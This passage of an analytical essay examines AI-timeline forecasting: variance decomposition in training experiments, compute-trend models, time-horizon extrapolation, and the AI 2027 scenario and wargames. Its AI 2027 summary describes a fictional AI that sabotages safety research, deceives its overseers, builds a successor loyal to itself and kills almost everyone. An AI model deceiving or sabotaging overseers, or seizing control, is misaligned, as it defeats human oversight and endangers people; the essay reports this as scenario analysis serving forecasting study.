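The analysis is "nested" because each seed belongs to one setup. The first run of setup A has nothing in common with the first run of setup B except its place in the table. Each score is the sum of three parts:

score = overall average + effect of the setup + effect of the seed.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the variance within each setup. For A, the deviations from the average are −2, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4. It is also 4 for the others, so the chance component is 4.
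2. Find the variance of the four averages. Their mean is 17 and their deviations from it are −5, 5, −4 and 4, so the variance is (25 + 25 + 16 + 16)/3 = 27.33.
3. Subtract the chance that remains in those averages. Each is an average of three runs, so the remainder is 4/3 = 1.33. The history component is 27.33 − 1.33 = 26.

History therefore accounts for 26/30, or 87%, of the variance between individual models. The usual significance test divides three times the variance of the setup averages (82) by the variance within setups (4), which gives 20.5. If the setups had no effect, a ratio at least this large would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

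The size of the history component is much less certain than its existence. If the effects are normally distributed, its 95% interval is wide, roughly 7 to 380, because the experiment has only four setups. The interval for the chance component, which draws on all 12 runs, is 2 to 15. Using six setups with two seeds each would also take 12 runs, and if the estimates stayed the same, the interval for history would narrow to about 9 to 170. The estimate of 26 for history applies to setups like these four. A developer who picked the four most unusual setups available would get a larger history component, just as including an extreme emissions scenario raises S.

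To learn whether later training erases history, the developer also needs scores from before that training. Suppose the four models scored 2, 22, 4 and 20 then. Their variance was 109, so the history component has fallen by about three quarters, to 26, while the standard deviation has only halved, from 10.5 to 5.1. Santos-Lopez and colleagues, who followed Travisano's method, reported standard deviations. When a standard deviation falls to a quarter, the variance falls to a sixteenth, so a comparison between an AI experiment and the bacteria has to use the same scale for both.

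### A version for AI models

The bacterial design would carry over to AI with one extra layer, so that researchers can distinguish a choice made in pretraining from an accident in it. They could pretrain models with six recipes that differ in one respect, such as how many documents about honest AIs the data contain, and use two seeds for each recipe. They would then make three copies of each of the 12 pretrained models and put all 36 through identical later training, changing only the seed. The variance of the final scores would have three components:

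σ²(recipe) + σ²(pretraining seed) + σ²(later seed).

Differences between trained models can come from a decision with lasting effects, from chance early in training whose effects last, or from chance late in training. The cross-tuning study of cognitive biases used only one pretraining run per model, so it could not separate the effects of decisions from those of early chance.

The researchers would test each model's capability and behaviour before and after later training. They could measure capability with programming problems. To measure behaviour, they could give the model tasks that it sometimes fails and compare its reports with the logs, which is needed to answer the character question. They should repeat each test several times, or the random sampling of answers will inflate the chance component.

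The bacteria suggest a conjecture: traits that later training rewards strongly will converge, while traits it barely touches will keep their history. For each trait, the researchers could calculate

R = history variance after later training / history variance before.

If later training rewards correct code and ignores honest reporting, R should be well below 1 for programming and close to 1 for honesty. However, programming and honesty differ in other ways, and programming skill might converge under any kind of training. To test for this, a second set of 36 copies could get later training that rewards honest reporting and ignores code quality. If the conjecture is right, R should then be close to 1 for programming and well below 1 for honesty. Biologists cannot easily swap the traits like this, because selection always favours fitness.

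Scores can also converge because the test is too easy. If every model gets 98% on a programming test after training, R will be close to zero even if the models would differ widely on harder problems. The tests therefore need to be hard enough that no group of models comes near the maximum.

R also doesn't show whether the models keep their order. In the invented example, setup B started 20 points ahead of setup A and finished 10 points ahead, and the other gaps also halved, so the effect of history shrank evenly. Later training could instead produce large differences unrelated to the earlier scores. Something like this happened when the model pretrained on examples of bad AI behaviour overtook the one without added documents. A plot of final scores against initial scores would distinguish the two cases, and a developer would need that plot before using an early test to choose which model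 to continue training.

The conjecture could be wrong in two ways, and either would be informative. If models became similarly honest without any reward for honesty, developers would have less reason to worry about what a model picks up in pretraining. If honesty still depended on a model's earlier training even when later training rewarded it strongly, as fitness still depended on history in Plucain's bacteria, cleaning up the pretraining data would be very valuable.

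### Costs, interactions and a single industry

Twelve pretraining runs are affordable only for fairly small models. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, but nobody is likely to pretrain a leading company's largest model 12 times for an experiment. Researchers could save money by branching all 12 runs from one half-trained checkpoint, but they would miss any effects of history from the first half of training. They could also use pretrained models that companies have released, but the effects of recipe and seed would be as hard to separate as in the cross-tuning study.

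Small models may also lack the trait being studied, in which case the experiment would find no effect of history because there was no trait to inherit. If the trait is present, researchers could repeat the experiment at three or four model sizes and see whether R changes steadily with size.

Interactions limit what a single experiment can establish, however large it is. Bundy and colleagues found opposite results for the strength of history in two new environments, and in Smith's experiment the effect of an added mutation often depended on the strain that received it. Likewise, an AI experiment with one kind of later training would only measure how well the effects of history survive that kind of training. Testing each additional kind would take another 36 runs, but these could reuse the expensive pretrained models.

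These experiments can help with the character question, which concerns models that a developer can copy and retrain. They help much less with the date question, because the date of the first Automated Coder depends on investment, laws and competition across the industry. The industry has only one history, so researchers cannot separate chance from the effects of earlier decisions.

Comparing countries or companies does not solve this problem, because they influence one another. Salganik and colleagues hid each world's download counts from participants in the others and excluded data from visitors who might have learned about them some other way. AI developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and, as the American companies using Chinese models show, build on one another's weights. If the American and Chinese industries both reached an Automated Coder in the same year, that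 would be weak evidence that the date was inevitable, because developers in each country would have been following the other's work.

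## What the spread in compute-trend models measures

A forecaster can run a simulation of the AI industry thousands of times and plot the results as a fan of curves that reach some milestone in different years. In most compute-trend models, the curves differ only because the forecaster entered different guesses as inputs, so they don't represent alternative histories.

### Two equations and forty curves

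The researcher Thomas Kwa built a model simple enough to take apart, which METR published in February 2026. It is based on the AI Futures Model but has 8 parameters instead of 33. It predicts f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, from two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E]).

S is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of each unit of computing power, and S′ is the rate at which S grows. C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

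As AI takes over tasks, people move to the ones that remain, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when f is 0.5 and 100 times as many when f is 0.99. The extra research raises S, which raises f further, but the exponents limit this feedback. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so putting 100 times as many people on each task multiplies research output by only 2.6.

| Parameter | Range | What the two ends mean |
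|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 or 67 times the effective compute |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | After a tenfold gain in S, keeping up the same growth rate takes 2 or 10 times the research output |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | AI already speeds up research 1.33 or 2 times |
| α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Labour counts for an eighth or a third as much as labour and computing together |
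| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Doubling both inputs multiplies research output by 1.74 or 2 |

Kwa describes these ranges as basically educated guesses. Kwa plotted 40 curves, each from one random draw of the parameters. Most reach 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s, with a median in 2032.

The equations contain no random element, so the same draw of parameter values always produces the same curve, and the chance term in the law of total variance is zero. The decision term is also zero, because all 40 curves assume the same future for staff and computing power. Staff numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The spread among the curves therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the parameters. If their true values were known, the model would produce a single curve, though the real industry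 could still depart from it.

Decisions strongly affect the model's forecasts, even though they add nothing to the spread. At the same midpoints, a year's growth in computing power raises research output by 93%, and doubling the staff over a year raises it by 16%. A government cap on the supply of chips would change every curve in the fan. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down, but no curve in the fan represents either exception.

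The ranges may partly reflect chance. The model uses a constant, β, to set how quickly improvements get harder to find, but next year's improvements depend partly on which ideas people happen to try. More data would improve the estimate of β's long-run average but would not predict what people will try.

### When the formulas are wrong

The AI Futures Model also draws its inputs from ranges. It replaced an earlier model that the same group published with *AI 2027*. The earlier model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. With middling inputs, it gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how time horizons grow. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later.

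The AI Futures Project attributes only about one year of the five-year difference to new estimates of the inputs. Another two years came from assuming that early AI tools speed up research less, partly because the old code contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The old median is at the 9th percentile of the new distribution.

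More simulations with the old model could not have revealed this, because every draw used the same formulas. A forecaster can allow for it by giving weight to several models, though this covers only models that someone has already built. Suppose two models are equally credible, each has a standard deviation of three years, and their averages are five years apart. The combined variance is 3² + 2.5² = 15.25, so the standard deviation rises from 3 years to 3.9.

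The forecasters adjust by hand for errors nobody has found yet. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly because of unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution at both ends. In August 2026 their colleague Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60%, as the AI Futures Project reports. These adjustments work like the reserve for "something else", except that Lifland and Halstead both assumed unknown errors would make the true date later. The next big surprise suggested an earlier date.

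The earlier model drew a long attack from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. In the version titotal examined, about 40% of the weight went to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1,

which never exceeds 10T₀. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. One reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date was still in 2026. The forecasters had given no range to the 10%, although few inputs mattered more. titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a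 few months.

The forecasters fixed several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they stood by their main conclusions. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that they never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that intuition plus a model beats intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building models, but it doesn't justify the width of the old distribution, which left out most of the uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The December model treats the shape as uncertain, and this is the input that could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

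In August 2026 the group set the threshold for an Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the three versions share the same assumptions about computing power and staff, and the same people guessed the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views.

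Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the estimate. Among those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff was February 2027.

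Filtering is the right way to learn about inputs if the formulas are right, but a result this unlikely is also evidence against the formulas. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of a model in which the result had a 4% chance, and 10% sure of a rival model in which it had a 40% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.04) = 47% sure of the first model. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in their own model but reached no strong conclusions.

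### From 27 hours to 2,000

The current time horizon and its doubling time give a rough date for an Automated Coder. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Suppose, for illustration, that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Reaching that would take log₂(2,000/27) = 6.2 doublings, or 6.2 × 3.6 = 22 months, which leads to September 2028. It would take 19 months with a doubling time of 3 months, and 31 months with a doubling time of 5 months.

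The 2,000-hour figure is the weakest part of this. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. He had in mind tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, but applying his figures to the 50% horizon gives waits of 9 and 46 months, respectively.

The starting point is uncertain as well. METR fits a curve to each model's results,

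p = σ(b × [log h − log t]),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In an examination of this method in March 2026, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often left a factor of 2 in either direction. The curve can also behave oddly. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the better results allowed a steeper curve. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

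If today's horizon is off by a factor of 2, the forecast date shifts by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Errors that affect only the newest models shift it more, because they also change the estimated trend. For example, if the latest horizon is actually 35% lower than measured and the measurement from a year earlier is correct, the horizon is 17.6 hours, the doubling time is 4.4 months instead of 3.6, and the wait grows from 22 months to 30.

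Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmarks, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If a 133-fold gap applied to METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours and stayed constant, it would add seven doublings, or 25 months, to the wait. The gap is probably smaller. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so 26.7 hours looks too long beside METR's 27 hours. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

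### Which input matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of a result. The simplest method changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. For example, the doubling time might be 3 or 5 months and the target 500 or 8,000 hours, each with even odds. The wait in months is then as follows.

| | Target of 500 hours | Target of 8,000 hours |
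|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 21.1 | 41.1 |

The middle case, with a doubling time of 4 months and a target of 2,000 hours, gives 24.8 months. Changing only the doubling time gives 18.6 or 31.1 months, and changing only the target gives 16.8 or 32.8, so the target looks slightly more important. The result reaches 41.1 months only when both inputs are unfavourable.

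Variance-based analysis uses all the combinations. The share of the variance that an input X explains by itself is

Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T),

where T is the wait. To calculate it for the doubling time, average each row of the table, find the variance of the two averages, and divide by the variance of all four entries. The result is 36% for the doubling time and 60% for the target. The remaining 4% is their interaction, which arises because a slow doubling time costs more when there are more doublings to get through. Adding the interaction to each input's own share gives its total effect, here 40% and 64%.

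Interactions can be much larger. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the wait stays under 36 months however high the target. Reaching a target of 2 million hours, or 1,000 years of work, then takes 29 months, compared with 58 if the doubling time is constant. A forecaster who changed one input at a time would therefore conclude that the target hardly matters if their middle case had accelerating growth, but that it matters a lot if their middle case had a constant doubling time.

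Kwa set one parameter to a series of values while drawing the others at random, and plotted the median date of 99% automation for each value. Higher values of β and 1/v delayed that date most. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034. It was 2036 or later only when 1/v was above 3.6 or both parameters were high.

Every such ranking depends on how wide a range the forecaster gives each input. Doubling the width of a range roughly quadruples the variance that the input contributes, so a forecaster can make an input look unimportant by being overconfident about it. An input with no range, like the growth of computing power in Kwa's model, accounts for none of the variance.

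### Adding chance and decisions

A modeller can add chance by letting each doubling take a slightly different time. The total wait is then the sum of n doubling times, the i-th of which is d + εᵢ months, where εᵢ is a random error with a mean of zero. If the errors are independent, long and short doublings partly cancel, so when each error has a standard deviation of one month, the total over 6.2 doublings has a standard deviation of √6.2, or about 2.5 months.

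The errors cancel less if a slow doubling tends to follow another slow one. If all the doublings share a single error, the standard deviation is 6.2 months, the same as from a one-month uncertainty in the doubling time d. A long run of bad luck and a misjudged doubling time can therefore look the same in the data. Past scatter around the trend roughly indicates the size of the noise, but much of that scatter is measurement error, since an error of a factor of 2 in a measured horizon amounts to a whole doubling.

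Chance events can also change a trend suddenly. Kokotajlo has suggested giving each year some probability that a new method will change the slope. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such change within 22 months is 18%.

To measure the effect of a decision, the modeller runs the forecast with and without it. Suppose that after one year a government or a group of companies halves the pace of progress. The remaining 10.4 months then take twice as long, so the total wait rises from 22.4 months to about 33. Kwa's model would need two series for computing power, one with the decision and one without. The modeller should run every draw under both series with the same random errors, so that the difference within each pair comes from the decision alone. The August version of the AI Futures Model can already simulate policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

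With all three elements in place, the law of total variance gives a meaningful split of the variance. In an illustrative example, the doubling time is equally likely to be 3 or 5 months, the slowdown has a 50% chance of happening, and the error is one month per doubling either way.

| Source of spread | Variance (square months) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in each doubling | 6.2 | 4% |
| Decision to slow down | 50.9 | 35% |
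| Ignorance of the doubling time | 86.8 | 60% |

The slowdown adds 7 months if the doubling time is 3 months and 19 months if it is 5 months, because a slower trend leaves more progress to be made after the first year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so the second row drops out, but a slowdown would still cause a delay.

### A lucky stretch or a new trend

This arithmetic assumes that the forecaster knows which trend to extend. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was 7 months, which would put 2,000 hours 43 months away instead of 22. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November 2026, so growth had not yet slowed.

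Pretraining loss is a newer and starker example. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Lucky random seeds are a poor explanation for the gap between the old and new trend lines. After six months, the loss on the new line is 0.067 below the loss on the old one. That is about eight times the standard deviation of 0.0082 across five repeated runs of a small model in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's models are far bigger and the text is different.

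A harder problem is that successive models also differ in size, data and method, and improvements may come in clumps. Anyone who looks for the best place to bend a trend line will find one, even in pure noise. With ten independent places to test, each at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false break is 40%. Real tests on the same series overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A fair way to test a bend is to generate thousands of artificial series with the same scatter and no break, find the best bend in each, and count how often it improves the fit at least as much as the bend in the actual data does.

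Even a real break in the trend may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use the computing power that had built up. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by 0.044, which takes three to four months at the new rate. The backlog may have been larger, since the stalled years lowered the old average. If gw is right, OpenAI's failure only delayed progress, and loss should fall at roughly its old rate again once the company has caught up.

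Other companies' data can help. In December Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's loss curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A bend at the same date in both companies' curves would suggest a common cause, such as help from AI, while a bend in only one would fit gw's account better. However, combining companies can mislead. A comment that nostalgebraist added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, to show how. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but someone who tracks only the best model could think the whole field had sped up twice. On this reading, Anthropic's recent acceleration may be the same one-time gain from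 reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data on Anthropic also fit both a jump and a steeper slope, with the jump coming when the company moved to its larger Mythos models and the slope afterward being 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump brings the forecast date forward once, whereas a steeper slope keeps bringing it forward. The cause of a steeper slope matters too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. Growth from added computing power would slow when the supply of chips does, but growth from AI doing research could speed up further research.

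Trends in different measures do not always change together. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four metrics, and on the fourth it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The trend in OpenAI's loss changes sharply in 2026, but the trends in two broad indices of capability do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, and a model that predicts each token better may not gain as much when it can write out a long chain of reasoning first. The indices are probably the better guide for the date question, because an Automated Coder has to finish long tasks.

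The next few models will be a better test than any refitting of the old ones, provided forecasters write down their predictions first. Loss should fall by about 0.02 over the following year if OpenAI's gains were a one-time catch-up, and by about 0.16 if the trend has changed. Until then, forecasters can weight each possibility and calculate a date under each. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. The steeper fall in loss had lasted nine months by November 2026, well short of the 22 months in the time-horizon calculation.

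## What scenarios and simulation games show about branching

Most compute-trend forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. *AI 2027* makes the decision whether to slow down its turning point and has one ending for each choice.

### How AI 2027 splits in two

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first, then a more hopeful one that branches off from the same story in October 2027.

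Writing this way made the scenario itself somewhat path dependent. When the project began, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could automate nearly all human work was around 2027. It had moved later by publication, but Lifland explained on AXRP that the team made few changes because shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

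By October 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues have it vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the two endings differ by two changed votes.

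If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and by 2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model and builds new ones that reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, though only a few of them have much say. The vote has a lasting effect because it decides who trains the next AI, which then helps to train the one after that.

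The vote doesn't affect when an Automated Coder arrives, because OpenBrain already has a superhuman coder by March 2027, seven months before the vote. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and only four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. The vote has a much larger effect on the AIs' character. Agent-4 deceives its overseers in both endings, but it passes its goals on only in the race ending.

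The two endings describe how the vote could affect the outcome, but they don't show how often either vote would lead to either outcome. For the race ending, the authors wrote what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they wrote what they thought would most likely leave humans in control, so they chose the events to reach that outcome. In the version of the slowdown ending on the AI Futures Project website, much has to go right after the vote: isolated copies of Agent-4 contradict one another's lies, researchers find a training method that works within about three months, nobody in power stages a coup, and China doesn't go to war. Lifland agreed on AXRP that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should.

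Comparing a typical path after one vote with a lucky path after the other exaggerates the effect of the vote. Suppose humans stay in control 30% of the time after a slowdown and 10% of the time after a race. Voting for the slowdown then raises the chance of humans staying in control by 20 percentage points, but humans keep control in one ending and lose it in the other, which looks like a difference of 100 points.

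The vote also depends on the earlier luck of catching Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like this, in which case there would be no memo to leak and probably no vote.

### Detail and probability

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168,

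or about 17%. A sixth such step would reduce it to 12%. Readers may nevertheless find the longer story more convincing, because each step gives a reason for the next. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

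But a story's ending can be more likely than the story itself, because other histories can end the same way. If the ending still has a 40% chance when the five-step story doesn't happen, its total probability is 0.168 + 0.832 × 0.4, or about 50%. Lifland makes a similar argument about the race ending, in which the AIs use a biological weapon. He considers the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to AIs with other goals. A critic therefore can't refute the conclusion by multiplying the probabilities of one story's steps. Lifland's argument still needs its own support, since nobody has written down most of the other histories.

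A scenario that always follows the most likely next event would be less eventful than most real futures. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month, yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, though each additional one would have been easy for critics to attack.

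Defenders of scenarios reply that their purpose is to expose mechanisms and decision points. The team tried for some time to write a good ending in which two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe, but found no version whose international politics seemed realistic. This failure raised a question worth studying, which is how long one country can slow down before a rival catches up. The failure is weak evidence that no such path exists, because the team could have overlooked one.

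The group's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes a much longer delay. It would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes it as a proposal, not a prediction. Improbable details matter less in a proposal, since people can try to make them happen.

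Writing more endings shows a wider range of possibilities. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios, which differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one organisation or several lead development. Each scenario has two endings, for a total of ten. This doesn't mean each ending has a 10% chance, because the number of endings depends on how the writers divided up the possibilities.

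### From a branch to a forecast

To turn the committee's vote into a measurable claim, a forecaster can estimate the risk of losing control under each option and take the difference:

effect = P(loss | do(slow)) − P(loss | do(race)).

Asking forecasters what they would expect *if they learned* that the committee had voted to slow down gives a different quantity, because the vote would also be evidence about what the committee had seen. In this invented example, OpenBrain's AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and the committee has some idea which.

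| | Chance of a vote to slow | Risk after slowing | Risk after racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Fairly safe AI | 20% | 5% | 10% |

After a vote to slow down, there is an 80% chance that the AI is dangerous, so the risk is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. After a vote to race, that chance is 20%, so the risk is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Slowing down reduces the risk whether or not the AI is dangerous, by 12.5 points on average, but the risk is 13 points higher after a vote to slow down than after a vote to race. The 25.5-point difference between these two figures arises because a vote to slow down is more likely when the AI is dangerous.

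One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that the committee ties 5–5 and tosses a coin to decide. The toss doesn't depend on anything about the AI, so any difference between the forecasts for its two results must come from the decision.

Published conditional forecasts reflect both the effect of the condition and what the condition would indicate about the world, to varying degrees. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus held a workshop with about 20 experts and professional forecasters. One question was whether AI agents would repeatedly improve the software that surrounds the model and lets it act. The median forecast was 90% without restrictions on how programs can call AI models and 67% with them. Participants gave such restrictions a 7% chance by 2027.

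The gap of 23 points may not measure the effect of the restrictions. Participants also gave a 5% chance that both these restrictions and export controls on models would be in place, and a 60% chance of self-improvement if they were. Together, the figures imply about an 85% chance of self-improvement under the restrictions without export controls. But only five or six people answered a typical question, and medians from such small groups need not be consistent with each other.

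Workshop participants also estimated a 30% chance that the United States would, by 2025, limit the computing power used in training if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that a disaster would build support for new rules. An early disaster would also have been a sign that AI was more dangerous than people thought, which could make limits more likely for other reasons. Forecasters can test at most one of the two forecasts, because the disaster either happens or doesn't.

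A policy's effect is easier to isolate when the forecasts with and without it assume the same level of AI ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI ability, but with safeguards in AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the figure fell to 0.4%. On these estimates, the two measures would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

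Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. They predicted that, in that case, job retraining would raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point and GDP growth by 0.2 percentage points. These forecasts estimate both the probability of a branch and the effect of a decision within it, whereas *AI 2027* estimates neither for the committee's vote.

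Other conditions only provide evidence about the risk. The experts in the epidemic study put the risk at 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Passing the test can't cause an epidemic, but it shows what the AI can do. If their overall estimate was 0.3%, they can have given this result at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. Most participants expected an AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was therefore soon out of date, as far as medians can be combined in this way.

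An even clearer case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, about a trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak, but cancelling the repeat would not make an outbreak less likely.

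### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Players in a simulation game make decisions themselves, whereas conditional forecasts summarise what people expect others to do. Organisers can also run the game again with new players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

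Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort before it learns what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", with effects on the scale of farming or the steam engine.

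Some patterns recurred across games. Companies almost always raced one another when research was public. Espionage was widespread, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In almost every game, facilitators offered the winning team the option to delay deployment, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

Other events varied from game to game. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take over Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. A few games included nuclear weapons. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke the agreement. Whether humanity came through safely nearly always depended on a final dice roll, even after a strong agreement.

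These patterns have different causes, and some of them are the game's own rules.

| Pattern | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | The designers built the game so that this happens unless governments act early |
| China nationalises companies more easily than the United States does | Facilitators made American attempts pass extra checks |
| China's government and its company act as one team | Players did this without instructions |
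| The final AI is safe or unsafe | Mostly dice, with odds that depend on earlier play |

The close cooperation between the two Chinese teams is the most informative result about people, because facilitators had presented the teams as separate. Even so, it shows only how the players thought Chinese leaders would behave. Most games took place in Britain, the United States or online, and at least 39 of the 43 included experts in AI or its governance.

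No team chose to delay, which is harder to explain. If about 40 teams had the option, the true rate of delay in this game is probably below about 7%. The players' choices may show how strong the pressure to deploy would be in reality. Players may also have wanted to see how the game ended, and losing an imaginary world had no real consequences for them. Offering a real prize for survival, and none for finishing first, would help distinguish these explanations.

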